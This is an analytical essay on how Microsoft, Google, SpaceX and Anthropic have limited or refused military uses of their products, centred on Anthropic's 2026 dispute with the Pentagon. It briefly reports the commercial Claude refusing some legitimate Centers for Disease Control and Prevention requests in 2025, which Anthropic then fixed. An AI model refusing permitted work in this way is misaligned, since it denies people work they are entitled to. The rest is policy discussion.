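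Microsoft has kept to this approach in 2026. According to Nolan, it accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose" for its AI on classified networks. It also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over being designated a supply chain risk. That designation means the government has found that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it excludes the supplier from them. Google filed no brief in support, although Turner had urged its lawyers to. Microsoft thus kept supplying the Pentagon while arguing against it in court, where officials can't simply ignore its advice.

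### Google's return to military work

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. At a staff meeting in January 2026 he said the laboratory was "leaning more" into national security work, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Claw Times. Tom Lue, a vice president, told the same meeting that the test was whether the benefits "substantially exceed the risks". Hassabis gave a reason close to Nadella's, that a leading technology company ought to work with democratically elected governments.

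By then Google had one of the four Pentagon contracts of July 2025. Documents disclosed through a lawsuit and described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that Google agreed, for pay, to "inform" the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on adversaries' use of AI and lead seminars on responsible use. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that letting them settle such questions subverts democracy.

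On 27 April 2026 Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The Pentagon may use them for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The agreement states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Axios, citing The Information, reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, takes this to mean that Google must remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use.

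These terms go further than Microsoft's 2018 pledge. Smith said Microsoft would supply the military, but he did not promise to remove safeguards on request. Under this agreement, Google gives up both contractual and technical limits and keeps a written opinion about two uses. It can still advise officials, criticise them in public or turn down the next contract.

Google has turned down other work. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The Next Web suggests that Google is separating general access to its models from building particular weapons. The distinction is real, but it depends on knowing the use in advance. Reviewers could weigh the benefits and risks of a drone swarm because the Pentagon had said what it wanted. They can't do the same for a general-purpose model on a classified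 network, where officials choose the uses later and need not tell Google.

More than 600 employees made this point in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on the day of the deal. They asked him to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed at 4 p.m., according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures.

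Turner signed it, though he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. He had written a 25-page alternative that would have excluded targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body would have advised the chief scientist and the chief executive, and a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any decision to override it. Hassabis passed the proposal to policy staff, and Turner never received an assessment. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away. This is the account of a participant who lost the argument, but the published terms support his main complaint, that the limits aren't binding.

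Employees had less leverage than in 2018. Layoffs had made them easier to replace, and a former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists people used to organise. Google's competitors had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would have deprived the government of less. Refusing might also have led to a designation like Anthropic's.

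### Whose refusal is it?

Google withdrew from the drone contest after its own internal review, without a public staff campaign beforehand. In 2018, employees forced a decision that management had resisted. The Pentagon loses a supplier in both cases, but it can plan more easily around a refusal by executives. Executives can state their limits before signing a contract that commits the company, whereas employees who petition make no commitments to the customer and may object after work has begun.

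Employees who sign a letter do not represent the public, because they choose themselves and voters cannot remove them. Many of DeepMind's employees work in London and have no more say in American defence policy than other foreigners do. Nadella was therefore right that 100 signatures should not determine what the Army may buy.

Turner's campaign shows how little this kind of pressure has to do with equal votes. He judged that Google would not care if 100 engineers quit, but might listen to ten who were hard to replace, or to just one. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. The plan depended on one man's market value. (Dean left Google in August 2026, and nothing public connects his departure to the deal.)

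Employees do not need a mandate from voters to withhold their own work, however. Christiano thinks a majority may not override liberal rights, including freedom of conscience and association, and employees who may each resign may also tell their employer together that they will. Several did leave, including a director who worked on Android security and resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had complained that the company told worried staff to trust its leaders, resigned in October over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). They withheld their own work without ending the Pentagon's access to Gemini.

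DeepMind's British employees are also seeking union recognition. Talks with management broke down, and on 12 November 2026 two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google replied that it had listened to both sides and acted in good faith. Unlike a petition, a ballot would show what most of the staff want. Two of the organisers told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that they want the right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. This would turn something like Smith's offer of a transfer into an enforceable right. But a transfer is less useful at a company with one general-purpose model, because anyone who improves Gemini also improves it for the Pentagon.

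Employees can also take their case to public institutions instead of their employer. In March 2026, researchers from Google and OpenAI, including Dean, told the court in a signed brief that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. In July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help plan a slowdown in AI development, Fortune reported, though that appeal was not about military use. Judges and legislators could reject both appeals, so neither group was exercising a veto. The court brief still hurt Google by adding to Pentagon officials' doubts about whether the company would stay.

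## Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel: limiting a service already in military use

When Google left Maven, the Pentagon had time to replace it. A supplier can do more damage by limiting a service that an army is using in a war. The Pentagon later said it feared Anthropic would do this. In September 2022 Elon Musk restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using.

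### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

Two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk replied within ten hours that the service was on. Its terminals are pizza-box-sized antennas that connect to satellites in low orbit. Reuters (2025) reported that Ukrainian troops used them to talk to commanders, aim artillery and fly drones.

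Many of the users probably did not know what limits SpaceX had set. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) delivered 5,175 terminals in March 2022. It had bought 1,508 of them, and SpaceX had donated the rest. SpaceX's terms for the purchased terminals prohibited their use in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *USAID Did Not Fully Mitigate the Risk of Misuse* (2025) found that the transfer papers for Ukraine's communications agency omitted this restriction. The Ukrainian agency sent 43 terminals to those regions that summer. It had promised USAID not to use the equipment for offensive or military purposes, but it passed most of the terminals to other bodies, which may not have known about the promise.

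### Crimea

On 7 September 2023, American news outlets published a story from Walter Isaacson's forthcoming biography of Musk. A year earlier, Ukraine had sent drone submarines carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. Isaacson wrote that Musk feared a nuclear response and secretly told his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and "washed ashore harmlessly".

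Musk objected at once, replying that Starlink had never been active there and that he had only refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson then withdrew his version, relying on Musk's own account. He said he had thought that Musk set the policy on the night of the attack, but Musk now told him that it was older and that "the Ukrainians did not know it" (Hetzner, 2023).

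Accounts differ on whether Musk turned off a working service. The Washington Post's correction, which The Daily Wire reprinted, states that he had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began, which would mean he had turned off a working service at some earlier date. By Musk's account, there was nothing to turn off, which would make his refusal closer to declining a sale. He wrote that the onus was "meaningfully different" in the two cases, according to NBC News' *Shaheen, Warren and Duckworth want to know if Musk limited Ukraine's Starlink* (2023). The drones would have lost their signal either way, because the Ukrainians believed they had coverage.

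Musk gave three reasons for refusing. He did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war, Starlink's terms prohibited offensive military use, and American sanctions on Crimea barred him from providing service there without government approval. Snopes asked the US Treasury to confirm the last point but had no answer by publication. If Musk was right about the sanctions, he was following American law, and his refusal was less of a private veto than it first appeared. According to The Kyiv Independent, he also said that he would have switched the service on if he had received "a presidential directive", but that none came.

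### Kherson

In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate and more serious episode from late September 2022, when Ukraine was fighting to retake the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said that on or around 30 September Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said this was why troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured the town.

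SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters, though he had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is strong, since two named people who were in southern Ukraine described it. They differed on its length, with one remembering several hours and the other several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from the three anonymous sources, and the claim about Beryslav comes from two.

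Musk's motive is even less certain. The three sources believed that he feared nuclear retaliation. On 21 September, President Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons, and a former White House staffer told Reuters that American security officials were worried too. Musk had been talking privately with senior officials for weeks and had asked them where and how Ukraine used Starlink. Reuters reported no American request for the cut. When the signal failed, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which could tell them little.

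### What the Pentagon's contracts changed

The Pentagon had no contract with SpaceX for Ukraine in September 2022, so it had no promise of service to enforce when Musk refused the Crimea request. Musk was supplying terminals free of charge at the time (Copp, 2023, *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*), although USAID and other donors had also bought some. That October, SpaceX complained about the cost, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had to telephone Musk. One Pentagon official said of Musk, "We are living off his good graces" (Farrow, 2023, *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*).

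In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was paying for Starlink in Ukraine but did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether or where SpaceX may still restrict the service. By December 2024 two contracts gave 3,000 terminals in Ukraine access to Starshield, a more secure military version, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024). Musk had said that the US government would own and control Starshield, but Bloomberg describes the service in Ukraine as an encrypted signal carried over Starlink, so it still seems to depend on SpaceX's network. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, and most presumably use the ordinary service.

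Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said after the Crimea story that the military needed "some assurances" that commercial systems would be available in wartime. A contract lets the government sue or withhold payment, but neither would restore a signal in the middle of a battle, and a contract doesn't create a second supplier. SpaceX's president said in 2023 that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized", according to SpaceNews. But in the 2026 war with Iran, American attack drones flew with guidance from Starlink, and SpaceX executives told the Pentagon that it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, as Jeans reported for Reuters in May 2026.

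The contracts moved some control over Ukraine's Starlink service from Musk to the US government, which is elected, but not by Ukrainians. The service was still not secure, because the United States reportedly used access to it to press Ukraine into a deal over its minerals, according to Windsor's *Starlink*.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022, collecting millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Officers used the calls to find bombing targets in Gaza, and to blackmail people or justify detaining them, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud to store* (2025).

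According to Lawfare, Microsoft had said earlier that, as far as it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. It told The Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited such use.

Brad Smith told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's reviewers had examined the company's own accounts, documents and emails but not the ministry's data, because the company promises not to read its customers' content. They found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, "We do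 not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." He said the company had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the review remained open.

Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy can't easily tell when one of them breaks its terms, so it may depend on leaks to enforce those terms. Microsoft had promised in 2019 not to withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies, and the promise included no exception for mass surveillance.

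### How the decisions differ

| | Starlink near Crimea | Starlink around Kherson | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish the limit beforehand? | Musk says its terms covered offensive use; the Ukrainians did not know there was no coverage | No known announcement | Yes, in its standard terms |
| Who decided? | Musk | Musk, according to three people | Executives, during a review by an outside law firm |
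| Could the user switch in time? | No | No | Probably |
| Was it the company's own government? | No | No | No |

Musk's appeal to Starlink's terms has some support. Under Starlink's 2025 US terms, the service is not "designed or intended" for use with weapons, and the company can suspend a customer without notice for a breach. That wording may have been added after the war's first year. Even if the 2022 terms were the same, they would not explain the Kherson cut well. The known restriction on location covered Donetsk and Luhansk but not Kherson, and switching off a whole area also cut off soldiers who only wanted to talk to their commanders. The press had also been reporting since March 2022 that Ukraine flew drones with Starlink. If this was a breach, the company tolerated it for six months and then acted without warning, so Ukraine had little reason to expect the rule to be enforced.

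The two users also differed in how easily they could replace the service. In 2022 USAID's contractor identified SpaceX as the only company in the world that could provide such a connection in Ukraine. Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to intelligence sources quoted in extracts from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Musk's order was therefore a veto while it lasted, while Microsoft's decision was closer to a refusal to take part. Microsoft's decision may also have done little for the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded. The digital-rights group EFF wrote to Amazon and Google about their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive reply.

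Neither company was refusing its own government. Musk said Ukraine's government was not in charge of American companies, and on most accounts of democratic authority he was right, because Ukrainian voters can't bind an American firm. But the United States was supporting Ukraine, so he was also interfering with the policy of a government he said he would obey. Three senators complained that SpaceX could interrupt a partner's defence "at Mr. Musk's whim". In Microsoft's case, the people whose calls Israel stored were Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who can't vote in Israeli elections. Israel's government may answer to its own citizens for the surveillance, but not to them, so the fact that it was elected gives Microsoft a weaker reason to defer to it.

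### Known terms and sudden decisions

An army that knows about a limit in advance can bargain over it, accept it or arrange a substitute. The Ukrainians who sent drones towards Sevastopol had no chance to do any of these. Published terms also restrain the company that wrote them, because others can challenge how it applies them. Israel could argue that its storage did not amount to mass surveillance, and critics could ask why Microsoft had not enforced the same rule against another customer. An owner who acts on his own view of the danger and explains nothing at the time is much harder to challenge.

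The decisions also required different kinds of knowledge. Microsoft had to find out whether a customer was breaking its terms, and its own records helped it do so. If Reuters' sources are right about his motive, Musk was judging whether a Ukrainian advance would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Under Raz's test, officials with access to secret intelligence have a better claim than Musk to make that judgement.

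Musk's fear of nuclear war was reasonable, and some senior officials shared it. His defenders could argue that nobody should wait for a contract amendment when such a war is possible. But Musk was already in contact with those officials and could have asked them to decide. An emergency may justify acting without notice to the enemy or the public, but it doesn't explain why the satellites' owner should make the decision.

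Microsoft enforced its standing terms less consistently than its appeal to them suggests. The Guardian reported that the unit had stored calls for about three years and that Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed the practice. Microsoft also decided for itself what counted as "mass surveillance". The more freely a company chooses when to enforce a rule, the less the rule helps customers predict what the company will do.

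A critic of both companies can also argue that giving notice does not settle who should decide. Musk and Smith hold no public office, yet Musk apparently stalled an offensive and Smith took tools away from an intelligence service during a war. Publishing a rule is fairer to the customer, but it does not make the company answerable to the people the rule affects. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that it merely chooses what to sell, but this understates the effect of that choice when an army has built its operations around the product.

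The objection is sound, but it applies to supplying a service as well as to withdrawing it. Starlink helped keep the Ukrainian state running, and no voters chose Musk's donation either. Governments can reduce this influence by not relying on one company. Poland has bought about 25,000 Starlink terminals for Ukraine, but for its own needs it uses other satellite systems alongside Starlink. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters that a country at war wants "duplicated systems, so that if one fails, you can still use the other". Polish officials acknowledge that using several systems costs more.

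## Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand, 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon, like Ukraine's army, relied on one company for a tool its forces used in combat. Anthropic's language model Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Emil Michael later said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses of Claude. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits, Anthropic refused, and President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

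### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which had taken over Google's work on Maven. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

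Anthropic's rules for these customers were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

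The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It delivered a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before putting it to use. After that, Anthropic could not change the model, shut it down or see what users asked it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from an official or a leak, much as Microsoft learned about Unit 8200 from The Guardian.

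A model's training can still limit what users get from it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected bad intent. The episode helps explain why Pentagon officials worried about values built into the product as well as the wording of the contract.

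Michael remembers the early contracts as much more restrictive. He told the Ruthless podcast that he found "25 pages of restrictions", including bans on using AI for battlefield management and defence against a missile attack (transcript in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions in the talks that followed, possibly including these.

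### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Michael from December 2025 to March 2026. In January Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

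Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy in an AI strategy dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) explained that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that already governs the use of force.

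Hegseth's order applied to every AI supplier, so the demand itself was more than a quarrel with one company. He was also open about the risk. In the strategy he wrote that moving too slowly would be more dangerous for the Pentagon than using AI with "imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably does what people intend.)

Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation. The Pentagon heard that Anthropic had questions about this use and began to doubt that the company supported its aims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026).

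Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in an operation. This was probably the Venezuela operation, though the US District Court does not name it in its August ruling. The evidence does not show whether the executive had a moral objection or doubted that Claude could do the job. Anthropic took no known step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. The Pentagon still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, even though advice is supposed to be the acceptable alternative to a veto.

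### Four days in February

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic spoke only of "good-faith conversations" after the meeting.

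Amodei publicly refused two days later, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and promised to keep Claude available for as long as it needed to switch to another.

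Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. He wrote on social media that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation shortly after the deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing business with the company. The US District Court noted that a firm that used Claude only to run its customer service chatbot could therefore no longer have been a defence contractor.

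The two sides disagree about how the talks ended. Michael said on the podcast that Anthropic pulled out on the Thursday before the deadline. But *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth posted the announcement. Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, writing "I think we are very close here". That email is better evidence than what he recalled on a podcast nearly six months later, and it suggests that the contract dispute could still have been settled when the punishment began.

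It is less clear how much the Pentagon had offered. In a 27 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said the Pentagon had not conceded either exception "in any meaningful way".

On 5 March, after receiving the designation letter, Amodei apologised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) for the tone of a leaked internal post attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI. He promised to keep supplying Claude "at nominal cost", with help from Anthropic's engineers, so that soldiers would not lose it during major combat. Anthropic also went to court, and in August a judge in California ruled the government's measures illegal. In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting in a separate case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has since asked the full appeals court to reconsider that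 2–1 ruling (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

### Amodei's case for the two limits

In his February statement, Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two exceptions with arguments about values, reliability and outdated law, which give a company very different grounds for being heard.

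The argument about values is that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", whether or not the law allows it. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on this question, but democratic government depends on the answer, because voters have a harder time removing officials who can track everyone organising against them. On Christiano's account, a clear violation of privacy would exceed an elected government's authority, though a court, not Anthropic, should judge whether a violation is clear.

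Amodei applied the reliability argument mainly to weapons. He objected that current AI systems are not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, but he does not oppose fully autonomous weapons on principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI systems more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept. The company had a similar worry that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

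Like Raz's pharmacologist, Anthropic knows its own subject better than officials do. But Hegseth had decided that delay was the greater danger, without denying that AI might fail, and that choice belongs to officials. Still, a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a job it thinks the product cannot do safely, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. Good enough technology would remove this reason for a limit, but not Amodei's further complaint that proper oversight for such weapons does not yet exist.

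Amodei argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because legislators wrote the rules before AI could exploit the gaps. For example, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He noted that intelligence agencies had acknowledged privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

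This argument requires the least deference to Anthropic's own values, because it leaves the decision to Congress. It also fits Christiano's view of what firms owe a democratic assembly, under which a company has a weaker duty to cooperate with a use that Congress has never considered. But Congress has known about these purchases for years. Opponents may have failed to win enough votes, in which case a company that treats their failure as a gap in the law gives them a result they did not win in Congress. Amodei would have to reply that AI has changed the practice so much that earlier inaction does not show what legislators would choose now.

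### The case made by Hegseth and Michael

Hegseth and Michael argue that the government decides which lawful uses are acceptable. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would determine the armed forces' future, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither chose Anthropic's leaders. Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that a manufacturer that sells the Pentagon a plane does not tell it where to fly.

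The comparison works well against a limit based on the company's values, but less well against one based on reliability, because aircraft also come with operating limits, such as a maximum load, and nobody calls those a veto. However, a pilot can exceed those limits in an emergency and answer for it later, while the Pentagon would breach its contract if it did the same with a prohibited use.

The two officials also say the law already addresses both of Anthropic's concerns. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict surveillance of Americans, and Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon also denied that it planned to use Claude for either purpose, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the officials' view, Anthropic was asking for a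 private guarantee against things that public rules already control, and by agreeing, the government would admit that its laws were not enough.

The surveillance laws are the stronger of the two protections because the Pentagon cannot change them itself, although they leave the gap that Amodei described. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. A contract limit would have bound later secretaries too, at least until they changed supplier.

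Michael's most concrete argument is that a commander cannot depend on a supplier's permission. He says he asked Anthropic's representatives about a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave him two minutes to shoot it down, and that they answered "call me". He says Anthropic denies this, but that about 20 people were listening. In a more restrained statement to the court, he said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call in real time to get an exception to a limit. The US District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the two limits.

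These accounts are closer than they sound. If a contract prohibits a use but lets officials request an exception, somebody has to make the request, and two minutes is too short for that. Anthropic may have meant the offer to be flexible, but it gave the company a say in a particular operation, which a fixed rule would not have done. It would have been better to agree the exception beforehand, as Turner proposed in draft terms for Google that allowed missile defence. Michael acknowledges that when he raised defence against a drone swarm, Anthropic's side said "I think we could work on that".

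Restrictions also make planning harder. CDR Salamander, a blogger who served at the NATO-led coalition's headquarters in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms to the limits that allied governments put on their troops in Afghanistan. In his example, a district has 2,500 coalition soldiers, but a commander may send only 100 of them on combat missions. An armed force with ten AI suppliers, each with its own exclusions, could face the same problem in every piece of software. The comparison has a weakness, because elected governments set the limits on those troops, and Hegseth thinks elected governments should set such limits.

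Michael added another reason in the four-page memo supporting the designation, warning that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic could not have switched off or altered a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government later backed away from the claim that it could. The remaining, narrower worry was that the company might build its own moral judgements into a future version. Hegseth had said nothing to Anthropic in February about Claude being insecure.

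### What the clause allows: the example of location data

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know how people move around an American city of a million residents. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell these records. The agency buys a year's worth. The records identify each phone by a code, without the owner's name.

Analysts working by hand could trace a few phones, but a capable model would let the agency trace all of them. The model would note where each phone spends the night and the working day, match those addresses to names, and add web browsing and financial records from other brokers. Officials could then find out who had attended a particular protest, mosque or clinic, without needing to suspect anyone of wrongdoing at any step.

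The agency's lawyers may well consider this legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as covering data that anyone can buy.

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the supplier would have no contractual ground for objecting. The clause allows whatever the law allows, so its limits would change if Congress banned the purchases or loosened the rules. Its democratic appeal is that elected legislators set those limits. In practice, though, the executive branch is the first to decide what "lawful" means. A court would rule only if someone brought a case, and the people in the database would not know they were in it. The telephone companies faced the same difficulty in 2001.

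Anthropic's limit would prohibit the project even if the courts found it lawful. But the limit is also open to interpretation, because the company must decide what counts as "mass" surveillance. Suppose the agency looked for foreign spies by buying data only on phones that had been near a missile base for some time. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, but most of the phones would belong to people who had done nothing suspicious. A contract could settle such cases by capping the number of people or requiring a stated reason for each search, though the two sides would still have to agree on the cap or the acceptable reasons.

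| Use of Claude | Anthropic's terms | "All lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Suggesting targets for a person to approve | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Choosing and attacking targets with no human decision on each | Excluded | Allowed if lawful |
| Profiling a city's residents from purchased data | Excluded | Allowed if lawful |
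| Wiretapping residents without a legally required court order | Excluded | Excluded |

The location example resembles what the two sides argued about on the last day. The source who told Axios about Michael's final phone call said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. This is one anonymous account, and it seems to conflict with the Pentagon's denial that it planned mass surveillance. Both could be true if officials do not consider analyzing purchased data surveillance. In that case, the two sides disagreed about what "surveillance" means as well as about who should decide.

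### Venezuela, Iran and the school in Minab

The limits still let the military use Claude for many purposes. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. Besides its reported use in Venezuela, Claude was part of the Maven system that American forces used for targeting in the war with Iran. That war began within a day of Trump's ban, just after the defence secretary had called Anthropic a security risk.

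During the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International attributed the strike to the United States, called it unlawful, and said it killed 156 people, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's part in American targeting. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that if it had, that use would not have violated the company's red lines.

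His answer follows from the terms. Anthropic's limit on weapons applies only when no human decides on each attack. If an officer asks Claude to analyse possible targets and then approves a strike, the officer has made the decision, so the limit doesn't apply even if the decision is bad. It does little to protect civilians from human error, faulty intelligence, or an officer who approves a long list of targets without checking it. Amodei also could not say whether Claude had been involved, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it. A supplier in that position can't investigate a disaster or learn from it unless the customer shares the details.

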